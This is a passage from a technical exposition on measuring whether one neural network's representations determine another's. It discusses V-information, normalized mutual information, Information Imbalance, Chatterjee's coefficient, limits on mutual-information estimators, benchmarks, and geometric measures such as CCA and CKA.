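Limiting how much a function can stretch distances rules out much less for whole layers than for single variables. For example, among 10,000 independent standard Gaussian points in 1,000 dimensions, nearly all pairwise distances are close to 45, and the extremes are about 39 and 50. A function can therefore map these points to 10,000 unrelated points of the same kind without stretching any distance between them by more than about 30%. Real activations are less spread out than this, but a wide layer may still need a stricter limit than smoothness.

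### Rounding activations or adding noise

One way to impose a limit is to round the activations, or add noise to them, before measuring information. One has to round or add noise to X, so that inputs with nearly equal representations in network 1 become hard to tell apart. The test then measures how well one can recover Y from X at a given precision. Rounding Y alone makes its entropy finite, but if X identifies the input, X still determines the rounded Y.

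Adding noise can overcome the triviality objection, because a network may then lose information about its input. But the result now depends on scale. Multiplying a column of X by 100 while keeping the same noise preserves finer detail, even though the multiplication is reversible. Mutual information therefore loses its invariance to all invertible maps, which was a main reason to prefer it to geometric measures.

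In wide layers, blurring the variables may also fail to merge any inputs. Rounding each of 512 variables to one of two values still leaves 2⁵¹² possible representations, so every input may still have a distinct one. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 on every variable would merge the closest two prompts in the first layer of Llama-3.1-8B, which were 0.001 apart. But in the last layer, where the closest two were 0.62 apart, one could still tell them apart 99.9% of the time. The objection can therefore fail in one layer of a model and hold in another.

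A measurement that relies on added noise may also not describe the actual network. *Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2022) points out that several studies add noise only to calculate the information and leave the network unchanged. Later layers can then use detail that the measurement discards.

### Networks with noise built in

Goldfeld and colleagues instead made the noise part of the network, adding Gaussian noise to every hidden neuron's output. A little noise barely changed the number of validation errors made by handwritten-digit classifiers, which was about 50 without noise and 51 with a standard deviation of 0.1. Errors rose to 86 at 0.2 and to about 2,200 at 0.5. With small amounts of noise, the internal representations also stayed similar to those of a network without it.

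With noise, the representations are no longer deterministic functions of the input, so the triviality objection does not apply. But exact determination also becomes impossible, because Y contains noise that cannot be predicted from X. Even two copies of one network, each with separate noise, would not determine each other. One can instead ask how much of Y's information about the input is recoverable from X. The limit that Kornblith and colleagues cited then becomes useful, since it keeps I(X;Y) divided by I(input;Y) between 0 and 1. Two noisy copies of the same network would score below 1, and their score would be a sensible reference point for other pairs.

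The drawback is that the networks people most want to compare are deterministic. A researcher would have to retrain them with noise or show that noisy versions resemble the originals. Results from small digit classifiers are also weak evidence about large language models.

### Restricting the function: V-information

Another remedy leaves the activations alone and restricts f. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, proposed a version of mutual information for an observer with limited means. One first chooses a family V of predictors, such as linear models or small neural networks. Each predictor q assigns probabilities to the values of Y after seeing X. The conditional V-entropy is the lowest average surprise that the family can reach:

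H_V(Y|X) = inf over q in V of the average of −log₂ q(Y|X).

H_V(Y) is the same quantity for predictors that ignore X, and the V-information from X to Y is the difference:

I_V(X→Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X).

If V contains the true conditional distribution of Y given X, I_V(X→Y) equals ordinary mutual information. For some other choices of V, it gives the share of variance that a regression explains. Unlike mutual information, it depends on direction, so I_V(X→Y) and I_V(Y→X) can differ. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) uses it to compare representations.

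In the squaring example, where X is ±1 or ±2 and Y = X², let V contain the logistic models, which turn a weighted sum of the variables in X into a probability that Y is 4. A nonzero weight on X doesn't help, because it raises this probability for one of −2 and 2 and lowers it for the other. The best model therefore gives each value of Y a probability of one half, so H_V(Y|X) is 1 bit and the V-information is 0, although H(Y|X) is 0. If network 1 also has the variable |X|, a logistic model can get arbitrarily close to certainty, and the V-information is 1 bit. Computing |X| from X makes existing information usable and so increases the V-information, but computation cannot increase ordinary mutual information. Encryption can make information less usable. *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information* gives the example of an encrypted sentence, which contains as much information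 about its sentiment as the original but much less that a model can use.

The triviality objection fails as long as the functions in V are too simple to recover the input and rerun network 2. Restricting V also excludes functions with a million shuffled strips. Xu and colleagues prove that one can estimate V-information reliably even in high dimensions. *Ordered V-information Growth* warns that estimates from finite data can still be too high, even with shallow networks as predictors.

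If V is too rich, the problem comes back. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) shows this for tests of whether a network implements an algorithm. These tests map the network's activations to the algorithm's variables, swap the values of those variables between runs, and check that the output changes as the algorithm predicts. The paper proves that, under fairly weak assumptions, any network matches any algorithm if the maps are unrestricted. With nonlinear maps, networks with random weights passed over 80% of the swaps. Linear maps avoid the problem, but they miss anything that a network encodes nonlinearly.

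The result therefore depends on V, so the choice of V needs a justification. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2022) argue in *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle* that V should match the component that reads the representation. They trained a predictor built exactly like a transformer's attention head to recover the grammatical structure of English sentences. It extracted 28.0 of an estimated 31.2 bits from the language model BERT, while a more constrained predictor extracted only 23. An untrained model with the same architecture as BERT yielded much less. This is good evidence that a restricted family of predictors can detect what training adds, which a measure of total information cannot, although the target was grammar rather than another network's activations.

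If X determines Y and Y determines Z, then X determines Z, but V-information may not carry over in this way. If V is a family of small neural networks, one network in V may predict Y from X and another may predict Z from Y, but none may predict Z from X, because combining the two may require a larger network than V allows. Linear maps do not have this problem, since applying one linear map after another is still linear.

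### Comparing a few variables

Comparing single variables or small groups of them, instead of whole layers, does not by itself remove the triviality. Goldfeld and colleagues note that a deterministic network can encode its input in arbitrarily fine variations in its activations, even in layers with few neurons, so one activation recorded with unlimited precision might identify the whole input.

The remedy works much better when combined with rounding. Dividing a single neuron's range into 30 intervals limits it to 4.9 bits. With 4,096 inputs, each interval holds about 137 on average, so many inputs collide. One can then check whether inputs that share an interval in network 1 also agree on a variable in network 2. If they do not, the first variable does not determine the second at that precision.

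This advantage disappears quickly with more variables. Three variables with 30 intervals each have 27,000 combinations, so 100,000 inputs would average about four per combination. Four variables have 810,000 combinations, and most inputs could again be the only one in theirs. The variables therefore have to be few or coarse, which is one reason to look for a summary variable such as a natural latent.

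The triviality objection concerns whole representations, so it has little force against this kind of test. But the test is narrower, because two layers can determine each other exactly even when no single variable in one matches a single variable in the other, as in the earlier example with a + b and b − a.

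## Information-theoretic measures, their estimators and their errors

Information-theoretic measures test whether one variable determines another, but under different restrictions. The extended forms of normalized mutual information and variation of information compare networks with built-in noise. Information Imbalance and Conditional Copula Entropy use only nearest neighbours, which limits them to fairly smooth functions. Chatterjee's coefficient compares single variables. Researchers have to estimate all five from finite samples, and estimates of mutual information are least accurate when one variable determines the other.

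### Normalized mutual information and variation of information

Both measures come from research on clustering, in which an algorithm assigns each input to exactly one group. Let U and V be the group labels that two algorithms give to the same inputs. Normalized mutual information (NMI) divides the information they share by the geometric mean of their entropies:

NMI(U,V) = I(U;V) / √(H(U)H(V)).

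Variation of information (VI) counts the bits they do not share:

VI(U,V) = H(U) + H(V) − 2I(U;V) = H(U|V) + H(V|U).

NMI is 1 and VI is 0 exactly when U and V determine each other. Like mutual information, both measures are symmetric. In the squaring example, where X determines Y but not the reverse, NMI is about 0.71 and VI is 1 bit. In the three-bit example, where neither variable determines the other, NMI is 0.5 and VI is 2 bits.

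*Comparing the information content of probabilistic representation spaces* (Murphy, Dillavou and Bassett, 2024) extended both measures to networks with random representations. Its main case is the variational autoencoder (VAE), which maps each input to a probability distribution, usually Gaussian, and passes on a random sample from it. If the distributions for two inputs overlap, later layers cannot fully tell the inputs apart, so the representation may lose information about the input.

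Entropy is a poor yardstick for such a representation, because

H(U) = I(input;U) + H(U|input),

and the last term is noise unrelated to the input. For example, suppose the input is one fair bit, and two identical networks each report it but independently flip it 10% of the time. Their outputs U and V agree 82% of the time, so I(U;V) is 0.32 bits. Dividing by the entropy, which is 1 bit, gives 0.32. Dividing by I(input;U), which is 0.53 bits, gives 0.60. Neither is a sensible score for two identical networks.

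Murphy and colleagues therefore replace H(U) with I(U;U'), where U' is a second, independent draw from the same network for the same input. In the example, I(U;U') is also 0.32 bits, so NMI is 1 and VI is 0. Two noisy copies of one network, the reference point suggested earlier, now get the best possible score. Without noise, I(U;U') equals H(U), and the formulas reduce to the original ones.

One drawback of this change is that a score of 1 no longer implies that one variable determines the other. In the example, knowing U still leaves 0.68 bits of uncertainty about V. Another is that VI no longer behaves like a distance. Suppose U and W are two independent bits of the input, and V contains one of them, chosen at random, and a label identifying which one. VI is 0.5 bits between U and V and between V and W, but 2 bits between U and W. Two representations with nothing in common can therefore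 both be close to a third, which matters to anyone who uses VI to group many networks.

### Two ways to compute them

Two networks have separate noise, so U and V are independent once the input is known. It follows that

I(U;V) = I(input;U) + I(input;V) − I(input;U,V).

The same formula, with U' in place of V, gives I(U;U'). Every term on the right is information about the input, which is easier to estimate because the network supplies the probability of each point u given the input.

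Monte Carlo estimation is more precise. One draws a random input, draws a point u from its cloud, and takes the logarithm of the ratio of that cloud's density at u to the average density at u over the clouds of all inputs in the dataset. The mean of this logarithm over many draws estimates I(input;U). With 60,000 to 200,000 draws, Murphy and colleagues had standard errors of about 0.01 bits or less. Averaging the density over half the dataset made little difference, but averaging over a tenth or less could distort the result.

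The faster route, which they call fingerprinting, uses a sample of n inputs and measures how much each pair of clouds overlaps. The measure of overlap is the Bhattacharyya coefficient

BC(p,q) = ∫ √(p(z)q(z)) dz,

which is 1 for identical clouds and 0 for clouds that do not overlap. If Bᵢⱼ is the coefficient for inputs i and j, then treating the sample as the whole dataset gives

I(input;U) ≥ −(1/n) Σᵢ log₂[(1/n) Σⱼ Bᵢⱼ].

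The table of coefficients for two representations together is the entry-by-entry product of their separate tables. After computing the tables, a researcher can compare hundreds of representations without running the networks again. However, NMI and VI add some of the lower bounds obtained from these tables and subtract others, so their scores are estimates, not bounds.

The fingerprint can also measure at most log₂ n bits, or about 10 bits for 1,000 inputs. It reaches this limit when no two clouds overlap, because each row of the table then averages 1/n. An ordinary deterministic network is the limiting case in which every cloud has shrunk to a point. If it gives every input a different representation, its NMI with any other network that does the same is 1, as the triviality objection predicts. Noise does not always prevent this, since most VAEs that Murphy and colleagues compared on almost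 18,000 car images kept all the images well separated.

### Information Imbalance

Information Imbalance needs only the distances between representations, so it can compare deterministic networks. Glielmo, Zeni and colleagues (2021), in *Ranking the information content of distance measures*, introduced it for choosing informative variables in scientific data. For each of N inputs, one finds the nearest neighbour in X. One then ranks all the other inputs by their distance in Y and notes the rank of that neighbour. The score is the average rank, rescaled:

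Δ(X→Y) = 2/(N − 1) × average rank in Y of the nearest neighbour in X.

If X and Y are unrelated, the neighbour is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to N − 1. The average rank is then about N/2 and the score is about 1. If nearest neighbours in X are always also nearest neighbours in Y, the score is 2/(N − 1), which is close to 0. A low Δ(X→Y) therefore means that X predicts Y.

The two directions can give very different scores. Let X be uniform between −1 and 1, and let Y = X². Inputs that are close in X have similar squares, so Δ(X→Y) approaches 0 as the sample grows. But an input's nearest neighbour in Y has the opposite sign half the time and may then be far away in X, so Δ(Y→X) approaches 2/3.

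Glielmo and colleagues use the pair of scores to distinguish four relations. Two low scores mean the representations are equivalent, and two high scores mean they are unrelated. If only one score is low, one representation contains the other's information. Two intermediate scores mean each representation has both shared and private information, as in the three-bit example.

These labels depend on scale. In one test dataset, a three-dimensional Gaussian in which z varied a tenth as much as x and y, (x, y) and (x, y, z) were practically equivalent by Information Imbalance, even though x and y give no information about z. Multiplying z by 10 is reversible but would change the scores. Like linear CKA, Information Imbalance is invariant only to rotation and uniform scaling.

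Δ(X→Y) also fails to detect functions that jump between neighbouring inputs. In the earlier example that swaps blocks of digits, X determines Y, but Δ(X→Y) stays high until the sample is large enough that nearest neighbours usually fall in the same strip.

### From ranks to entropy

Information Imbalance can be connected with entropy by replacing each distance from an input with the fraction of all inputs that lie closer to it. This fraction, which statisticians call a copula variable, is uniform between 0 and 1 however the original distances were distributed. Let c be the copula variable in Y for pairs of inputs that are nearest neighbours in X. Then c is uniform if the representations X and Y are unrelated, and concentrated near 0 if X predicts Y.

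Information Imbalance is twice the mean of c. One could instead use the entropy of c, written H here and measured in nats (1 nat is about 1.44 bits). H is 0 if c is uniform, and becomes more negative as c becomes more concentrated. Of all distributions over positive numbers with mean m, the exponential has the largest entropy, 1 + ln m. Since m = Δ/2, it follows that

Δ(X→Y) ≥ 2 exp(H − 1).

Acevedo, Mascaretti and colleagues (2025), in *A quantitative analysis of semantic information in deep representations*, cite this bound as the Information Imbalance's basis in information theory and note that it becomes tight when the two representations are most aligned. The bound is loose for unrelated representations, where it gives 0.74 and the Information Imbalance is 1. H is an entropy of distances between inputs rather than H(Y|X), so a low Information Imbalance shows local predictability but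 does not estimate the conditional entropy.

Umar and Laio (2026), in *Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural Networks*, use the entropy directly. Their Conditional Copula Entropy (CCE) is −H, so it is 0 for unrelated representations and has no upper limit. To estimate it, one collects the N neighbour ranks, divides the range of ranks into M ≈ √N equal bins, and computes

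CCE(X→Y) ≈ ln M + Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the share of ranks in bin i.

The main attraction of CCE is that it has an exact formula in some simple cases, which let Umar and Laio check simulations of linear networks against theory. For two Gaussian variables with correlation ρ,

CCE = −½ ln(1 − ρ²) − ½ρ².

The first term is the mutual information, so CCE is lower by ½ρ². At ρ = 0.9, the mutual information is 0.83 nats and CCE is 0.43. At ρ = 0.3, they are 0.047 and 0.002, so CCE is much less sensitive to weak relations. With 2,500 inputs and 50 bins, chance unevenness among the bins would give even unrelated representations a score of about 0.01, which is more than the CCE at ρ = 0.3. The estimate also cannot exceed ln 50, or 3.9 nats.

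### Chatterjee's coefficient

Chatterjee (2019), in *A new coefficient of correlation*, proposed a score for how close one variable is to being a function of another. One sorts the n inputs by X, replaces the values of Y with their ranks r₁, …, rₙ in that order, and adds up the jumps between consecutive ranks. If there are no ties,

ξ(X,Y) = 1 − 3 Σ |rᵢ₊₁ − rᵢ| / (n² − 1).

Two ranks picked at random differ by (n + 1)/3 on average. If X and Y are unrelated, the n − 1 jumps therefore add up to about (n² − 1)/3 and the score is about 0. If Y is a function of X, the jumps are small in a large enough sample and the score approaches 1.

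As n grows, ξ approaches a ratio of variances. For each threshold t, define an indicator that is 1 if Y is at least t and 0 otherwise. The limit is the variance in these indicators that X explains, summed over thresholds, divided by their total variance, summed the same way. Chatterjee proves that this limit is 1 only when X determines Y. In the four-value squaring example, the limit is 1 from X to Y and 0.2 from Y to X.

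Francis Galton's sweet pea data from 1875 show both the strength of Chatterjee's coefficient and a risk in using it. Galton recorded the mean diameter of sweet peas in 700 pairs of mother and daughter plants. The ordinary correlation is about 0.35. Chatterjee's coefficient is about 0.11 from mother to daughter, but 0.92 from daughter to mother. The daughter-to-mother value is high because each recorded daughter size occurs with only one mother size. For example, all 46 daughters recorded at 13.77 had mothers of size 15, and all 37 recorded at 13.92 had mothers of size 17.

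Chatterjee attributes this pattern to some quirk in how Galton's data were collected or recorded. Daughter size does determine mother size in the data, as the coefficient indicated, but only through a lookup table with no biological meaning. An activation that happens to identify the input would score highly for the same reason.

Without ties, the coefficient is at most (n − 2)/(n + 1), which is 0.86 for 20 inputs and 0.997 for 1,000. As a test of independence, it can be less powerful than slower methods. Ansari and Fuchs also show that, under some regularity conditions, nearly identical distributions within standard families have nearly equal scores. These families include distributions with elliptical contours, such as the Gaussian.

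Comparing layers requires a version for several variables. *A multivariate extension of Azadkia-Chatterjee's rank coefficient* (Huang, Li and Wang, 2025) allows both X and Y to be vectors. Its estimate converges to its limit whenever Y is not constant. The algorithm's running time grows as n(log n)ᵈ, where d is the number of variables in Y, so it is better suited to a few variables than to a layer of hundreds. The triviality objection also still applies to a version for whole layers.

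### Why strong relations are hard to measure

Estimates of mutual information can err in either direction, but they tend to be too high when the variables are unrelated. If a researcher divides each of two unrelated neurons' ranges into 30 equally common intervals and counts how often each pair of intervals occurs among 4,096 inputs, chance unevenness in the counts will produce an estimate of about 0.15 bits. With more variables, each input may be the only one in its cell of X, and the estimate of H(Y|X) is then 0 even if X and Y are independent. Shuffling the Y values across inputs exposes this error, because the shuffled data give the same result.

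When X determines Y, or nearly does, the usual error is in the other direction. Suppose X is uniform between 0 and 1, and Y is X plus uniform noise of width η. Their mutual information is about log₂(1/η), which is about 10 bits for η = 0.001 and 20 bits for η = 0.000001, although X predicts Y almost perfectly in both cases. So when X nearly determines Y, mutual information mostly measures how small the remaining noise is, and a finite sample contains little evidence about that.

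Gao, Ver Steeg and Galstyan (2014), in *Efficient Estimation of Mutual Information for Strongly Dependent Variables*, prove this for a popular family of nearest-neighbour estimators. These estimators assume that the density is uniform within a small box around each data point and its k nearest neighbours. If Y is nearly a function of X, the points lie along a thin curve and most of the box is empty. When X and Y are both one-dimensional, the best-known of these estimators cannot return more than ln(N − 1) + (k − 1)/k nats from N samples. The number of samples needed for an accurate estimate therefore grows exponentially with the true mutual information. In the example above, 20 bits would require at least on the order of a million samples, and probably more, judging by simulations.

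Gao and colleagues also offer a correction, which fits a narrow, tilted rectangle to the neighbours and uses its volume instead of the box's. On simulated noisy functions with 5,000 samples, the corrected estimate kept rising as the noise shrank, while the ordinary nearest-neighbour estimates levelled off. The correction assumes the relation is nearly straight within each neighbourhood, so it too depends on the function being smooth.

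Estimators that use neural networks have limits of their own. InfoNCE trains a network, called a critic, to recognise which y in a batch of K candidates belongs to a given x. If T(x,y) is the critic's score for a pair, the estimate is the average over the batch of

log₂ [exp(T(xᵢ,yᵢ)) / ((1/K) Σⱼ exp(T(xᵢ,yⱼ)))].

The sum includes the true pair, so the ratio cannot exceed K and the estimate cannot exceed log₂ K, which is 10 bits for a batch of 1,024. *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data* (Abdelaleem, Martini and Nemenman, 2025) reports simulations with batches of 128 in which InfoNCE leveled off at the expected 7 bits while the true mutual information kept rising.

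MINE, another critic-based method, avoids this ceiling. It takes the average of the critic's score T on true pairs and subtracts the logarithm of the average of exp(T) on shuffled pairs. Rare pairs with very high scores can dominate the second average, and a sample may miss them, so the estimates vary widely. SMILE, a variant, limits the critic's scores to reduce this variation, but it overestimated high mutual information in the same simulations.

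A better estimator cannot fully solve this problem. In *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, McAllester and Stratos (2018) consider any method that computes a lower bound on mutual information from N samples and is correct at least 99% of the time for any distribution. They prove that, with a probability of at least 96%, the computed bound is at most 2 ln N + 5 nats, which is about 47 bits for a million samples.

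The proof compares two distributions that we cannot tell apart from a sample of size N. The first has a huge number of rare values. The second replaces these with equally likely values, whose number is a large multiple of N². A sample from either distribution will almost never contain one of these values twice, so the pattern of repeats looks the same. But the second distribution has an entropy of only about 2 ln N plus a constant. A method that must be right for every distribution therefore has to give an answer low enough for the second, even when the data came from the first. Mutual information cannot exceed entropy, so the same restriction applies to estimates of mutual information.

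The table shows what these limits mean for a comparison with 1,024 inputs, if X and Y are continuous and Y is a smooth function of X.

| Measure | True value | Best value it can report |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest-neighbour estimate, single variables, k = 1 | Infinite | 10 bits |
| InfoNCE, one batch | Infinite | 10 bits |
| Lower bound valid for any distribution | Infinite | About 27 bits |
| Conditional Copula Entropy, 32 bins | Infinite | 5 bits |
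| Chatterjee's coefficient, single variables | 1 | 0.997 |
| Information Imbalance | 0 | 0.002 |

Estimates of the two measures with a fixed scale can come close to the true values because these measures capture how well X predicts Y relative to chance, rather than the number of bits. Another option is to divide Y into coarse intervals, which limits the information to be estimated. For a neuron with 30 intervals, for example, the limit is 4.9 bits, below every ceiling in the table.

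When Y is coarse, one can also support a claim of determination more directly, by finding a small upper bound on H(Y|X). McAllester and Stratos show that their limits do not apply to upper bounds on entropy. To get the bound, one trains a predictor of Y from X, as for V-information, and measures its average surprise on new inputs. If that is 0.05 bits, H(Y|X) is at most about 0.05 bits, apart from ordinary sampling error. Poor predictions are much weaker evidence against determination, because a better predictor might exist.

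McAllester and Stratos propose estimating mutual information by using predictors to estimate H(Y) and H(Y|X), then subtracting. Their experiments suggest that this can measure large values from samples of realistic size. But each entropy estimate is an upper bound, and the difference between two upper bounds is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the mutual information, so the result has no guarantee.

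### Benchmarks with known mutual information

No estimator is reliable everywhere, so it matters how each performs on data whose true mutual information is known. A researcher can make such data by starting with simple variables whose mutual information is known and distorting them reversibly, which leaves the true value unchanged. Abdelaleem and colleagues point out that no estimator can give unchanged estimates under every reversible recoding.

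Their tests illustrate this. Neural estimators and a method based on CCA all worked well on 10-dimensional Gaussian variables X and Y with moderate mutual information. When they cubed Y, a reversible change, the CCA method failed but the neural estimators still gave reasonable results. When they passed X and Y through separate random neural networks, every estimator gave values that were too low.

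The last test most resembles a comparison of two networks, but it is hard to interpret because Abdelaleem and colleagues attribute the low values to the random networks not being fully reversible. If so, the networks lost some information, and part of the gap is not due to estimator error.

They are more optimistic about wide layers because, if only a few underlying variables link X and Y, the number of samples needed depends mainly on the number of those variables and much less on the width of the layers. In one set of tests, they got reliable estimates for 500-dimensional data from as few as 256 samples. However, researchers rarely know in advance how many variables two trained layers share. Their procedure also repeats the estimate on smaller subsets of the data and treats the result as unreliable if it drifts with sample size, a check that would be useful in any comparison of networks.

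Other benchmarks suggest that low mutual information is much easier to estimate than high mutual information. *Multimodal Datasets with Controllable Mutual Information* (2025) tested several popular estimators on ten sets of 10,000 image pairs. The true mutual information ranged from 0.03 to 1.39, and all the estimates rose with it. *Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation* (2025) tested values from 2 to 10 bits, using Gaussian data, images of handwritten digits, and the language model BERT's representations of film reviews. Each batch contained 64 pairs, so ordinary InfoNCE could not exceed 6 bits. A modified version, InfoNCE-anchor, followed the true values most closely on all three kinds of data.

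*Towards Diverse and Comprehensive Benchmarks for Mutual Information Estimation* (Foresti, Franzese and colleagues, 2026), the broadest recent comparison, tested nearest-neighbour methods, critics such as InfoNCE and MINE, and a method that uses diffusion models, which in theory has no ceiling at high mutual information. Each type beat the others in some settings. The remaining obstacles it lists include the exponential need for samples, numerical instability and sensitivity to small amounts of added noise. This sensitivity is severe when one variable nearly determines the other, because a tiny change in the noise can then double the true mutual information, as the example with noise of width η shows.

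Another kind of test uses two representations, one of which determines the other by construction. *Intrinsic Dimension Correlation* (2024) compares images of handwritten digits with the final representations that a random, untrained 15-layer network computes from them. Its measure, a stand-in for normalized mutual information, stayed above 0.75 as the network became more nonlinear. The measure therefore detected a relation that linear methods can miss, though the relation did not involve learning.

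### Two simulations with small representations

Murphy and colleagues tested NMI and VI on nine artificial representation spaces with one or two dimensions, each of which represented 64 data points as Gaussian clouds. For comparison, they also trained a classifier on each space to identify the data point from a random draw from its cloud, and then compared the classifiers' average predictions. Two spaces counted as similar if their classifiers confused the same points.

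VI ranked the pairs of spaces in much the same way as this yardstick, without training classifiers. The fingerprint method agreed closely with Monte Carlo estimation and was about 100 times faster. Three of the spaces arranged the points essentially along a single line, bent in different ways. Linear CKA did not detect their similarity, nor did stochastic shape metrics, which align clouds by transformations such as rotation. Two other spaces each split the data into two groups, and only NMI, VI and a version of CKA based on the overlap of clouds rated them as similar.

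This is good evidence that NMI and VI capture what later layers could use, at least when the clouds are known. It is weak evidence about how well they can be estimated, because 64 points hold at most 6 bits and the researchers knew every cloud exactly. The version of CKA that used the same overlaps behaved much like NMI, so part of the advantage came from accounting for the noise rather than from information theory.

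Acevedo and colleagues tested the direction of prediction on 2,500 samples of Gaussian data. In their first simulation, X had 10 independent variables and Y = BX + noise, where B was a 10-by-10 matrix. They varied the rank of B, which is the number of independent combinations of X's variables that Y depends on. At rank 1, X predicts Y up to the noise, but Y leaves nine of the ten dimensions of X unknown.

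The Information Imbalance Δ(X→Y) was clearly lower than Δ(Y→X), correctly indicating that X is the more informative representation. CKA, neighbour overlap and representational similarity analysis (RSA), which here correlates the ranks of distances in the two representations, all tracked the strength of the relation. They could not show its direction because each gives the same score when X and Y are swapped. The comparison did not include another directed measure such as linear regression, which should also have worked here because the relation is linear. The simulation therefore shows that a directed measure is useful, but not that Information Imbalance is the best one.

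In the second simulation, X was a Gaussian vector with 100 components and Y contained only some of them, so X determined Y exactly. Information Imbalance again showed the right direction, but its size can be misleading. If Y is a single component, a Gaussian approximation gives about 0.83 for Δ(X→Y) and about 0.95 for Δ(Y→X). Both values would suggest a weak relation, even though X contains Y. One component contributes on average only a hundredth of the squared distance in X, so nearest neighbours in X need not be close in Y.

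With 100,000 components, the gap between the two directions became small. CKA was close to 1 even when Y had a small fraction of the components, so it barely differed between small and large overlaps. Information Imbalance was more sensitive than neighbour overlap when Y contained few of the components, and less sensitive when Y contained most of them.

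## Geometric measures, and how they score random and stretched data

In Acevedo and colleagues' simulation with 100,000 components, CKA was close to 1 even when Y contained only a small fraction of them, probably because the simulation had 40 times as many variables as inputs. When variables outnumber inputs by that much, CKA is high even for unrelated random data. Geometric measures can also be wrong in the other direction, with scores near 0 for two representations that are linear functions of each other. For Gaussian data, the size of both errors can be calculated with a little algebra.

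### How each measure works

Let X and Y be the activation matrices of networks 1 and 2 on the same n inputs, with each column's mean subtracted. The size of a matrix M, written ‖M‖, is the square root of the sum of its squared entries.

| Measure | Score | Changes that leave it the same |
|---|---|---|
| CCA | Average of the canonical correlations ρ₁, ρ₂, … | Any invertible linear map |
| SVCCA | The same, after dropping low-variance directions | Rotation, uniform scaling |
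| Procrustes distance | Smallest ‖X − YQ‖ over all rotations Q | Rotation; uniform scaling if X and Y first get size 1 |
| Linear CKA | ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖) | Rotation, uniform scaling |
| Kernel CKA | The same comparison, with a kernel in place of dot products | Rotation; uniform scaling if the kernel's width adapts |
| RSA | Rank correlation between the two sets of distances | Rotation and uniform scaling, for Euclidean distances |
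| mKNN | Average share of k nearest neighbours in common | Anything that keeps each input's k nearest neighbours |

CCA first finds the weighted sum of X's columns and the weighted sum of Y's columns that correlate best with each other. It then keeps finding the next best pair among combinations uncorrelated with the earlier ones, until it has as many pairs as the narrower matrix has columns. The score is the average of these correlations or of their squares. A direction with a millionth of the variance counts as much as one with half of it. Kornblith and colleagues point out that two networks that match only in their largest directions can therefore score the same as two that match only in their smallest.

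SVCCA first keeps just enough high-variance directions to explain a fixed share of the variance, often 99%, and then applies CCA. The first step removes low-variance noise, but also any low-variance direction the network uses.

Procrustes distance measures how far apart the two representations remain after the best possible rotation. Its square is

‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2‖XᵀY‖\*,

where ‖XᵀY‖\* is the sum of the matrix's singular values, the factors by which it stretches space along its main directions. If the widths differ, one can pad the narrower matrix with columns of zeros. Unlike VI for noisy representations, Procrustes distance obeys the triangle inequality, so two networks that are both close to a third cannot be far from each other.

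Linear CKA compares two n-by-n tables, XXᵀ and YYᵀ, which hold the dot products between each network's activations for every pair of inputs. Multiplying matching entries and adding the results measures how well the tables agree. The total equals ‖XᵀY‖², which is the squared covariance between the networks' variables, summed over all pairs of variables. Dividing the total by the product of the tables' norms puts the score between 0 and 1.

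Kornblith and colleagues show that linear CKA resembles CCA with each direction weighted by its variance, so a few high-variance directions can determine the score. Suppose two networks each have 100 independent variables. They share one variable, which has a variance of 100, and the other 99 are unrelated between the networks and have a variance of 1. The shared variable accounts for about half of each network's total variance, but linear CKA is 0.99. The average canonical correlation is 0.01.

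Kernel CKA replaces the dot product with another measure of similarity, usually exp(−distance²/2σ²), where a smaller σ gives more weight to close pairs. This lets it detect nonlinear relations. In the example where X is ±1 or ±2 and Y = X², linear CKA is 0, but kernel CKA is 0.28 with σ = 1 and rises to 0.58 as σ approaches 0. In Kornblith and colleagues' experiments on trained networks, linear and kernel CKA usually gave similar results.

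RSA lists the distances between all pairs of inputs in each network and computes the rank correlation between the two lists. Researchers often use 1 minus the correlation between two inputs' activations as the distance. Rotating a representation can then change the RSA score, because the correlation between activations depends on how activation is spread over individual variables.

For mKNN, let N_X(i) and N_Y(i) be the sets of input i's k nearest neighbours in the two representations. The score is the average over inputs of

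(number of inputs in both N_X(i) and N_Y(i)) / k.

mKNN does not depend on how inputs beyond the k nearest neighbours are arranged. In Nielsen and colleagues' construction with reordered clusters, CCA is close to 0, but mKNN would be 1 if each cluster moves as a rigid block, contains more than k inputs, and stays well apart from the others.

### More variables than inputs

CCA's invariance to invertible linear maps is a problem when layers are wide, as the theorem by Kornblith and colleagues mentioned earlier shows. Suppose a measure s gives the same score to X and XA for every invertible matrix A. If X and Y are n-by-d matrices of rank n, then s(X, Z) = s(Y, Z) for every representation Z. Rank n means that no input's representation is a weighted sum of the others', which is possible only if d is at least n.

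The proof constructs a linear map from X to Y. We extend X to an invertible square matrix X′ by adding d − n rows, and extend Y to Y′ in the same way. The matrix A = X′⁻¹Y′ is invertible and satisfies X′A = Y′. The first n rows of this equation are XA = Y, so s(X, Z) = s(XA, Z) = s(Y, Z). With 1,000 inputs and 4,096 variables, a trained layer and random noise would therefore get the same score against any other network.

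CCA becomes unreliable well before that point. With n inputs, centred columns lie in a space of n − 1 dimensions, and the columns of a random matrix Y with d variables span d of them. A random direction has on average d/(n − 1) of its squared length within that span, so the mean squared canonical correlation between unrelated representations of equal width is d/(n − 1). With 512 variables, that is 0.5 for 1,025 inputs and still 0.05 for about 10,000.

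Linear regression has the same problem when its fit is measured on the training inputs. Testing the fitted map on new inputs stops chance agreement from raising the score. But if there are more variables than training inputs, many maps fit perfectly, and one has to choose among them, for example by penalising large weights. The penalty makes the result depend on the scale of each direction, so it is no longer invariant. Kornblith and colleagues show that, with suitable normalisation, CCA with such a penalty approaches linear CKA as the penalty grows.

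### One stretched coordinate

Measures that depend on scale also have a drawback. Let X have 100 uncorrelated variables with a variance of 1, and let Y equal X except that its first variable is multiplied by a nonzero s. Each representation is a linear function of the other, so CCA is 1 for any such s, and linear regression fits perfectly in both directions.

The covariance matrix of X has size √100 = 10. The covariance matrix of Y has s² in its first diagonal entry and 1 in the other 99, so its size is √(s⁴ + 99). The covariances between X and Y are s for the first variable and 1 for each of the others, and their squares add up to s² + 99. Hence

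linear CKA = (s² + 99) / (10√(s⁴ + 99)).

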